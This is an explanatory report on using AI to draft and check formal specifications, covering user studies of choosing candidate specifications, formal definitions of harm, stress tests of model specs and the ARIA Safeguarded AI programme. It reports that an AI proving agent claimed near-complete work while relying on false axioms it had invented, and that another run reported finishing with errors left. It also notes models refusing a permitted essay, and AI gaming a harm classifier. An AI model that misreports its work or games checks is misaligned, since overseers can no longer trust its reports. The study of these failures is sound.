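No algorithm can decide in general whether the results of one query in SQL, the standard language for database queries, always include another's. An earlier system called APEL avoids this problem by comparing SQL queries on one fixed database, so it can miss differences that would appear only with other data. Its users also had trouble judging the results, even with small databases, especially when a query involved calculations. To judge a query's result, a person has to check it against the underlying tables. An access-policy case is much easier to judge because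 it consists of one person, one action and one file, however long the policy is.

In languages such as Dafny's, which can make statements about all whole numbers or about lists of any length, no algorithm can always decide whether two specifications are equivalent. A solver may still find a case on which they disagree. If it finds none, the user may not know whether the specifications are equivalent or the solver stopped too early.

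### Do people choose better with cases?

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with programming experience, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For regular expressions and for access policies, they compared three groups of 50. The control group read a description and chose from a list of candidates, as a developer might after asking a chatbot for several drafts. Its members could also answer that no candidate was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups judged cases in PICK, one with the candidates in view and the other without.

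The table gives the share of participants who found the correct candidate. For the dates problem, which had no correct candidate, it gives the share who recognised this. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group (p < 0.05).

| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
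| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both groups that judged cases did better than the control group on every problem. Neither difference was significant for variable names or the technology policy. The difference was significant for times of day only when the candidates were hidden, and for the grading policy only when they were visible. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem. The table has fourteen comparisons with the control group, so one of the weaker results could well be due to chance. Dividing the significance threshold by fourteen to allow for this leaves only the results for words and dates significant.

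Those two problems also show what people miss when they read candidates. The words had to have at least two letters, with a b in every even position. In the control group, 19 of the 50 participants chose a pattern that matches only words of even length. This pattern rejects "aba", which the description allows, though it looks right at first. The correct pattern accepts "aba", so PICK can find this word and prompt the user about it.

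For the dates, 32 of the 50 control participants chose a candidate even though all four were wrong. The most popular candidate, chosen by 19 people, swapped the long and short months, so it accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. None of the 13 control participants who said they regularly used regular expressions got both words and dates right.

On the access policies, participants who judged cases were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate, even though one of the candidates was correct. Control participants who went wrong usually chose a policy similar to the correct one. Eliminating every candidate at least alerts the user to a problem, whereas a slightly wrong policy may go unnoticed until it lets in someone it should have kept out. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

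### Novices and temporal logic

For LTL, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people who were not expected to know the language and never showed them a formula. The participants judged traces against statements about a panel of coloured lights, such as "Red is on in exactly one state". One of the nine candidate formulas for this statement was F(r ∧ X G ¬r), where r means that the red light is on. It requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, so it also accepts a trace in which red is on for the first two steps and then stays off. People who knew LTL had written this formula, but a novice can easily see that the trace has two red states.

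The candidates came from two earlier studies, including *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people with LTL training translated the same statements. The novices were right in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0 per cent). The trained participants were right in 104 of 240 (43.3 per cent) in one study and 59 of 134 (44.0 per cent) in the other.

Most of this advantage came from the statement about exactly one red state, the only one on which the novices did significantly better. On a statement that red stays on for a while and then goes off for good, they did slightly but not significantly better. On the third, which requires blue to be on at the same step as red or at a later one, they appear to have done worse. In the study data, published separately as *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), the novices' odds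 of success on this statement were 0.47 and 0.64 times those of the trained groups, though neither difference was significant. The researchers also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained participants. They found that this was so for the three statements together, but the test was inconclusive for the third alone.

The comparison favours the novices, because they chose from a set that included the correct formula, while the trained participants had to write one. It still suggests that people who can't read LTL can use traces to choose an LTL formula about as reliably as trained people write one. But 44 per cent of the novices' attempts failed. In the other two experiments, participants who judged cases got about a third of them wrong.

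The researchers also kept the policies short so that the control group could read them, whereas real policies can cover hundreds of roles. They expect PICK to have a greater advantage on long policies, which nobody can compare by eye, but they did not test this. The participants were paid strangers with no stake in the result, and engineers might take more care. The researchers did not compare PICK with any other tool that uses examples.

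A language model wrote the candidates for times and dates, but the researchers wrote those for words and variable names to reflect common mistakes. For the policies, a model wrote the correct candidate and the researchers altered it to make the wrong ones. The experiments therefore mostly show how well people choose from a good set of candidates, not how often an AI system provides such a set.

### How many questions it takes

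If people never make mistakes, choosing between n candidates takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no questions, because k questions can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers and each candidate needs its own pattern. Four candidates need at least two questions, and 28 need at least five. To get close to this minimum, each case has to split the remaining candidates roughly in half.

Sometimes no case splits the candidates in half. Suppose seven candidate rules for a medicine store each close it on a different day of the week, and each case consists of one nurse asking to enter on one day. If the user answers that the nurse may enter, that rules out only the candidate that closes the store that day, so the choice can take six questions. In *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) prove that the smallest set of cases sufficient to tell n candidates apart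 has between log₂ n and n − 1 members.

PICK generates new cases in response to the user's answers. Cunha and Macedo instead generate all the cases in advance, so that an expert such as a doctor can judge them in one sitting without a formal methods specialist present. Their tool works with Alloy, a specification language in which the user limits the number of objects of each type. This limit makes the analysis decidable, but two candidate specifications that agree on every case within the limit may still disagree on larger ones.

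Cunha and Macedo tested the tool on 28 requirements from student exercises. The candidates for each were the correct specification and the students' most frequent mistakes. An algorithm that finds the smallest possible set of cases often failed to finish within a minute as the number of candidates grew. A faster algorithm always finished in that test, but its sets tended to be about twice as large. With 28 candidates, it produced a median of 14 cases. They believe judging 14 cases is much easier than comparing 28 specifications, which is plausible, but they did not test this with users.

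Asking the fewest possible questions also has a disadvantage, because the answers may not reveal that every candidate rule is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two cases are enough to tell apart four candidate rules for who may hold keys to a secure laboratory. The two cases allow four patterns of answers, and each pattern fits exactly one rule. Whatever the user answers, one rule will appear to be right, even if all four are wrong.

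PICK's users had to answer many more questions than the minimum. In the LTL study, participants who found the correct formula judged a median of 8 traces when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine. In theory, two, three and four traces, respectively, could have been enough. This is partly because the version used in the experiments required four upvotes for a winner and two downvotes to eliminate each of the other candidates.

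### Wrong answers and missing answers

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often people answer such questions correctly. Their tool, Socrates, chooses between candidate programs instead of specifications. They gave 18 computer science students two types of question. In the first, the students saw a concrete input, such as a table or photograph, and had to give the correct output. They were right 64.1 per cent of the time. The second type was multiple choice. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? The students got 88.5 per cent of these right and took about as long as on the first type.

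The low figure probably understates how well people would do with PICK, because accepting or rejecting a case is easier than producing an output. In photographs, for instance, students often overlooked an object they should have marked. But the experiment shows that detailed concrete cases can be hard to judge.

A multiple-choice question for the pump might be: "After an approved dose, may the pump give another one at once, or only after a new approval?" The question covers a whole class of traces, so the user does not have to work out the general rule from single examples. However, the options must be translated from logic into English. Barnaby and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o for this and do not formally verify its translations. They consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because their formulas use a small, fixed vocabulary, but a mistranslated option could lead the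 user to choose the wrong program.

A simple calculation shows how wrong answers add up. Suppose a person judges each case correctly with probability 90 per cent, independently of the others. In PICK, every wrong answer gives the correct candidate a downvote. If one downvote were enough to eliminate it, its chance of surviving eight cases would be

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

With a threshold of two downvotes, it also survives a single mistake, and the chance rises to

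0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 81%.

After 14 cases, the chance has fallen to 58 per cent, so asking more questions can do harm as well as good. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who has misread the description will misjudge every case that depends on the same point. A threshold of two gives little protection against these repeated mistakes.

Sometimes there is no correct answer yet. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a pattern that should match the names of countries in North America. People disagree about whether these include Caribbean countries, and a better language model would not settle the question. Similarly, the pump's engineers may not know whether two approvals in advance can cover two doses. They can mark the case "unsure", but then it doesn't eliminate any candidate. To make progress, they have to ask someone with the authority to decide, and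 two doctors may give different answers.

### When every candidate is wrong

If all the candidates contain the same error, they agree on every case that would expose it, so no distinguishing case can reveal it. The method therefore depends on having candidates that differ in the right places. Prasad and colleagues list four ways to obtain them:

- Ask several different AI systems.
- Ask one system several times, with settings that make its answers more varied.
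- Make small changes to the text of a formula to produce mutants.
- Make changes that reflect mistakes people are known to make, such as leaving out the G that applies a rule at every step.

The first two can fail because of shared errors, which Dai and colleagues note occur even between different models. Changes based on known mistakes can add a reading that none of the models produced, but only if researchers have already catalogued the mistake.

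Monty, the system described in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), has one language model write five formal versions of an English sentence about a Java method. The table shows the results for 96 sentences with two recent models.

| Model | First draft correct | At least one of five correct | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 88 | 8 |
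| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 89 | 7 |

GPT-5.5's first draft was wrong for 11 sentences, and for 8 of those the other four drafts were wrong too, so a perfect choice between the drafts could have corrected only 3 errors. For Claude Opus 4.8, it could have corrected 2 of 9. For the remaining errors, people could at best have discovered that none of the drafts was right. Asking one strong model for more drafts did not help much here, but these were short statements about familiar data structures, and the proportions may be different for longer or vaguer requirements.

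Monty can also show the user a case on which two drafts disagree. For example, one sentence states that a list will contain an inserted element at the chosen position. Two drafts of it differ only if the element is "null", Java's marker for a missing value, so Monty presents that case as a question. It does this only when one plausible draft holds in tests of the program and another does not. For each of the two models tested on the main collection of 416 sentences, only nine sentences led to a question in which one of the drafts was correct. A program with access to the correct specification replaced the user, so the experiment does not show how people would have answered.

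Some methods can expose an error that all the candidates share. PICK lets users add their own cases and can ask the language model to suggest interesting ones. When only one candidate is left, PICK can also generate cases the candidate accepts and cases it rejects, and the user may notice a mistake among them. But with no second candidate to direct the search towards the error, whether the user finds it depends largely on luck.

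A user also cannot rule out every remaining error by judging more cases. ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) study when a finite set of labelled examples is enough to identify an LTL formula uniquely. If any LTL formula is a possible rival, no finite set is enough, because there is always another formula that agrees on every case in the set and differs on some trace outside it. The candidate that best fits the user's answers may therefore still differ from the user's intent on a trace that nobody has looked at.

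More traces would not reveal the pump's missing dose limit either, because they record only that a dose occurred, not how large it was. Somebody has to add the amount to the events in the trace before any case can show that the limit is missing.

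## Can this work for broad safety properties such as avoiding harm?

Experiments so far have used specifications for things like sorted lists, access rules and coloured lights. People may misread such a specification, but they usually agree on whether to allow a case once they understand it. With "avoid harm", people may fully understand a case and still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Requirements for vehicles and other machines that contain neural networks fall somewhere in between, and some engineers want to use AI to formalise them.

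### One requirement for a rover

REACT, a design from NASA's Ames Research Center, combines drafting, choosing between candidates and testing in one process. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) illustrates it with the requirement that, once an experimental rover is on a designated path, it must keep moving and reach a traffic cone.

A language model first rewrites the requirement as several candidates in restricted English, whose fixed grammar gives each sentence exactly one meaning. The original sentence doesn't specify, for example, whether the rover may stop briefly to let somebody pass. REACT finds differences in meaning between the candidates and presents them as traces or concrete scenarios, which the engineer accepts or rejects, much as in PICK. Existing software then turns the remaining candidate into a formula. Finally, REACT checks the whole set of requirements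 for conflicts and generates test cases, each linked to the requirement it tests.

The formulas are in LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end. In LTLf, a recording that stops before the rover arrives violates the rule "the rover eventually reaches the cone". In ordinary LTL, no finite recording can violate that rule, because the rover could still arrive later. Using LTLf therefore makes the rule testable, but someone has to decide how much time the rover has to reach the cone.

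Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper". They work through only this one requirement and report no measurements, so nobody knows how often REACT's candidates include the right reading or how often engineers would pick it. In the experiments with PICK, people who judged cases still often failed to find the right candidate.

### A formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that formal definitions of harm and causation would turn "never cause harm" into a formal specification. They acknowledge that neither concept is easy to formalise, but cite proposals for both, including *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022). Halpern also co-wrote the position paper.

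The simplest definition of harm is counterfactual. An action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues discuss two well-known problems with this definition. In the first, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm. In the second, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the definition implies that Batman harmed him.

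Their own definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect each other. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. The model also includes a default utility d, the standard against which to judge the outcome. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if there is an alternative action x′ for which two conditions hold:

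- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: Taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is strict if a further condition holds for that alternative:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would actually have produced.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because the definition's test for causation replaces x with x′ in the model but may hold other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The golf clubs case fails condition H1 because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs and is no worse off than the default.

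A case involving a self-driving car is difficult for the definition. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. It is designed to give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. Since that is too long, the car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered round the obstacle. Let the utility be 0 for hitting the vehicle, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 1 for no injury, with a default of 1.

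Suppose the car can only do nothing or steer into the fence. The definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle. Bob would then have been uninjured if the car had not steered into the fence, so steering into it harmed him. It was not strict harm, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. The verdict changes if the model also includes alerting Bob, and Bob is right about his driving.

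| Action | Utility for Bob | Harm? | Strict harm if alerting is not an option? | Strict harm if alerting is an option and works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steer into the fence | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alert Bob | 1 | No | – | No |

This makes the definition hard to use in a specification. When the model has only two options, a rule against all harm forbids both, so no controller can satisfy it. A rule against strict harm allows the fence, but only until somebody adds the third option to the model. If an AI system drafted the model and left that option out, every formula could be correct and the proof would still succeed. Beckers and colleagues see their definition as a way to state exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, and do not claim to settle who is right about the car.

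The choice of default raises a similar difficulty. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, where nobody expects one. Now suppose a patient on the drug pump is in pain because the doctor is slow to approve a dose. If the default is freedom from pain, the pump may harm the patient by waiting, but it doesn't if the default is the patient's condition on arrival.

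Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what somebody did with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues object that the definition based on a default utility counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it lets people choose any contingency that results in harm. If both objections are right, a specification based on the default action would sometimes permit harm, and one based on the default utility would sometimes forbid harmless actions.

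### Ways round a full definition

Engineers can avoid defining harm by using a condition that is sufficient for safety but easier to state. In a reply to critics, one of the position paper's authors gave the example of a virus. Predicting what a virus will do to a human body is far beyond current models. It may be easier to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to allow the virus only if no pair would let it enter a cell. This condition is too strict, because it rules out some useful gene therapies. It also doesn't cover every kind of harm, since a virus that cannot enter human cells could still destroy crops.

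The same author suggests pairing a capable AI controller with a simple backup. The specification requires only that the backup can always bring the system back to a safe state, not that every action of the AI controller is safe. Before each step, software checks whether the system would still be recoverable shortly afterwards, and if not, the backup takes over. Engineers then have to specify only which states are safe and what the backup can do. That is realistic for a drone, where a safe state might be hovering or landing, but a safe state is harder to define for a system that gives financial advice.

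Another approach is to specify the system as a whole instead of its neural networks. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of formal rules with an order of priority. In situations the designers did not foresee, a backup system keeps the car to a smaller set of core rules. Their other examples are less precise. For household robots, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they do not suggest how to formalise it.

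A specification can also leave a single concept to a neural network and state everything else in logic, which is Level 4 on the position paper's scale. Mavridou and colleagues do this for the rover, whose rule depends on whether it is on the path and whether it has reached the cone. Their tool SemaLens passes each camera image to CLIP, a model trained on images and text, which scores how similar the image is to a caption for each condition. A condition counts as true if its score is above 0.4. In the example, the rover's images satisfied the rule from the third one onwards.

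The logic in this rule is exact, but "cone" means whatever CLIP scores above 0.4, which might include an orange barrel. If CLIP misjudges one image in a thousand and the camera takes ten a second, it makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can measure this error rate because people agree on which pictures show a cone. They could train a network to recognise harm in the same way, but the people labelling the examples would disagree about the difficult ones. An AI system optimising against that network could also score well by producing harmful outcomes that the network fails to recognise.

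### When written principles conflict

AI developers already give their models broad rules about harm in prose documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI systems to find cases that these rules do not settle. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence", that Claude models had shown in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user who has to persuade a company's board to move its computing to the cloud wants a paragraph that promises savings of 50 per cent, with no caveats.

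For each request, the researchers also had the models write versions in which the user leans towards one of the two values. After they removed failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that differed enough from each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each scenario from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and this scale served to score the answers. The measure of disagreement for a scenario x among a set of models M is

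D(x, M) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. A scenario counted as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5, which means that at least two models were three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies follow different rules, so disagreement between them does not prove that any one document is unclear. The researchers therefore separately checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the spec. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The table gives the results for three random samples of 1,000 scenarios.

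| Sample | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed in 0.7 per cent of scenarios where the models disagreed little, and in 9.7 per cent where they disagreed a lot. They examined some of these cases and found contradictory principles. For example, the document requires models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, either helping or refusing may break a rule.

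The results depend heavily on the judges. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. Overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it and judged that it complied with the rules, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The researchers checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not carelessness.

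Like distinguishing cases, this method cannot find a problem on which all the models agree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals break the rule that models should present any point of view on request. A search for disagreement would have missed this case because the models hardly disagreed, but the compliance check found it.

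The study tested rules written in prose, so it is evidence about formal specifications only by analogy. A solver can sometimes prove that no behaviour satisfies two formal rules at once, so nobody has to rely on judges who read the text differently. But formalising the rules would not remove the conflict between helping researchers and stopping attackers. The people writing the rules would still have to decide which one takes priority, as in the rulebook for cars.

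### The ARIA programme

The largest test of these ideas may come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, and runs until the end of 2027. It originally set out to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

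In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to train specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this training to software tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

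Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, expects that as AI systems take over more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will therefore need to examine these with particular care. The programme aims to build tools for several parts of this work:

- Authoring: people and AI systems write models and specifications together, moving back and forth between ordinary language and formulas.
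- Elicitation: the tools help people articulate what they want, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several people.
- Auditing: the tools look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people can judge whether a specification deserves their trust.

These are close to the uses of AI that the position paper proposed in 2024, but they are still aims. Ammann gives no results for any of the three, and calls it an open question how far people can rely on AI for such work. The results ARIA describes are mostly groundwork. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

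The thesis also suggests a way to specify harm without defining it completely, by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. For Bob's car, doing nothing means a serious crash. If the rule requires only that the car do no worse than that, it allows hitting the fence, but it also allows any other manoeuvre that injures Bob even slightly less than the crash would. The rule works better where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a machine that makes DNA to order.

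### Are useful specifications out of reach?

Some critics doubt that anyone can write specifications that matter for advanced AI. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which to derive guarantees. He gave the example of the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

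Dickson also thinks a weaker guarantee would help little against the most serious threats. Few people would be reassured by a proof that a DNA machine makes a bioweapon at most 1 per cent of the time, especially if somebody is trying to misuse the machine. His argument is mainly about the world model, but it also applies to specifications, because they can refer only to things the model represents.

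Another participant in the debate raised a problem with the specification itself. Suppose a program has to communicate with other computers, and a sequence of ordinary messages would trigger an unknown bug in a database server. Engineers can specify that the program sends no messages, but then it would be useless. To specify that it sends only harmless ones, they would need to know about every bug in every machine it might reach.

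Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop at which researchers drafted the position paper, but does not believe its core claims. He finds the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", though he supports formal tools as an addition to current practice. He also complains that advocates keep changing the scope, from well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility to present or near-future AI in general when they argue that the approach is important. He wants a demonstration project rather than more papers.

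The position paper's author replied that a specification can state which conditions are acceptable in a particular setting, such as a power grid or a supply chain, without capturing everything people value. AI systems can help by producing surprising consequences of a draft specification. The author also conceded that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

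With this concession, neither side expects a formal specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, so the critics are right for now about "avoid harm" in its most general sense. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope also has some basis. The position paper opens with threats to human survival and includes household robots and medical diagnosis among its examples, while the reply concentrates on infrastructure and industry. The reply answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, for instance by making it harder for AI systems to attack power grids or make pathogens.

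For narrow software properties, the evidence favours the advocates. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter that carries people. This does not contradict Dickson, because the proofs covered the software and not the helicopter's flight. But attackers often get in through software, and a specification such as "this program never reads another program's memory" is precise and useful.

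For systems that are partly physical but well understood, such as a power grid or a DNA machine, the two sides disagree about whether any condition is in fact strict enough to guarantee safety and loose enough to allow useful work. The position paper suggests DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier than ruling out every dangerous sequence, because the specification can be a list, but the list will not include newly invented pathogens. Whether the broader check on a virus's proteins would work is an empirical question that a working system would answer. ARIA's eight current projects are about software and hardware, so their success would not resolve this part of the disagreement, but ARIA hopes to extend the tools to physical systems later.

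Persuasion is harder still. The reply says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and one critic asked how anyone would specify that a system must not do this. The reply proposes restricting what the system can communicate, which avoids the need to define manipulation. If software can prove that a problem has only one correct answer, the system can either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information of its own choosing. A choice among 1,024 acceptable answers can carry up to 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. However, many valuable tasks, such as writing a report or planning a project, have an enormous number of acceptable answers, so the system's choice could convey much more.

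### Whose intent counts

Even a perfect method for turning intent into formulas needs to start from somebody's intent. Suppose a hospital has three options for its drug pump: a fresh approval for every dose (F), approvals that doctors can give in advance (A), or an override that lets nurses give urgent doses without approval (N). Doctors, nurses and patients rank them differently:

- Doctors: F, then A, then N.
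- Nurses: A, then N, then F.
- Patients: N, then F, then A.

If each group has one vote, F beats A, A beats N, and N beats F, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the hospital chooses, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Better tools can show each group exactly what it is voting for, but they don't remove this cycle. The hospital needs a decision rule, and different rules may produce different winners.

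Similar disagreements occur on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,002 members of the public helped write principles for a language model, and different groups prioritised conflicting values. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open challenges. She wants methods that let diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Her goal is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". People would still have to decide who counts as affected, and what to do if disagreements remain after reflection.

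Somebody also has to choose the level of risk. If a proof shows that the pump gives at most one wrong dose per million, hospitals that give 20 million doses a year should expect up to 20 wrong doses. A second approval might reduce that number, but some patients would then wait longer in pain. A verifier can check whether a design stays below a given limit, but it can't determine whether faster relief justifies 20 wrong doses.

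The distribution of risk also matters. One policy might expose a thousand patients to a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, while another is certain to injure one particular patient. The expected number of injuries is one in both cases, but many people would accept the first policy and reject the second. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, is not always appropriate. A specification that limits only the expected total would treat the two policies as equally safe.

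## How much time does AI help save in specification and alignment work?

"AI saves time" can mean saving time on writing specifications, on proving that systems meet them, or on alignment research as a whole (all the work of making AI systems act as people intend). The most impressive figures so far are for proofs, and readers can easily mistake them for figures about specifications.

### Half a day against five months

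In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which their AI system, CryptoProver, verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind some of the encryption in the messaging app Signal. This took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees. In November 2026 Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that an AI tool had verified Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, and that the same job had previously taken three specialists five months. Its figures come from this experiment, but CryptoProver did not verify the protocol, which is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages.

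The most important part of the specification was written before the timed work began. The five-month project was an earlier verification of the same library, and its web page, the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying*, lists both formal specifications and proofs among its features. Sun and colleagues kept the contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the functions that other programs call, such as "compress", which encodes a point on a curve as a string of bytes. They also kept the definitions that the contracts use and a collection of trusted facts about arithmetic, and they chose the order in which to prove the modules. An AI agent running Claude Fable 5 then had to write everything between the trusted facts and the contracts.

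The only specifications in that work were internal ones, which state intermediate steps of the argument. Verification catches harmful mistakes in these. If an internal specification is false, the agent cannot prove it, and if it is too weak, the proof of the contract that depends on it fails. The agent wrote a false one during the run and corrected it after a counterexample. A mistake in a top-level contract is more dangerous because no further proof depends on that contract.

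The experiment did not measure any time saved on the top-level specification, because it measured only work on proofs and the internal specifications that support them. The five months included some specification work, but Sun and colleagues do not say how much. They warn that the two durations are "not directly comparable", because five months is calendar time rather than hours worked, and the 11.4 hours leave out all the preparation. They expect a large reduction in human effort but did not measure it. Two of the eight authors also work for &Truth, a startup building verification tools.

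As part of the preparation, the researchers had to learn when to distrust the agent. An early version of CryptoProver, whose only task was to fill in missing proofs, reported that it had completed 97.1 per cent of the work. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of these were false. One stated that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point. An automatic check already rejected changes to the specification, and it worked throughout, but the researchers had forbidden new axioms only in the agent's instructions. They later added an automatic check for new axioms. When they gave the main task to the same model without CryptoProver's tools and checks, it stopped after 7.4 hours and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained.

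Sun and colleagues also verified an implementation of ChaCha20, an encryption method with a published standard. People wrote the formal specification and validated it independently, and the agent then produced the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The 15 minutes cover only the proof, and the researchers don't report how long people spent on the specification.

### Signal's own code

A separate project, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026, did verify code that implements Signal's protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Researchers and AI models worked together to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote the proofs. To test the method, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and in both cases the system proved that the code was insecure.

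Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which people have to trust. The trusted text is only 0.4 per cent as long as the proofs. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as writing that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". If so, even instant proofs would have saved them less than half of their total effort.

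DeepMind compares the four weeks with the years such work has historically taken expert teams, not with the time a team took to do the same job without AI, so they are not a measured saving either. The researchers also had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Google did not disclose the cost.

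### Where the time goes

Other recent projects found that AI made proofs much cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust code. The researchers tested AI models on seven hard proofs that they thought would each take a person hours to write.

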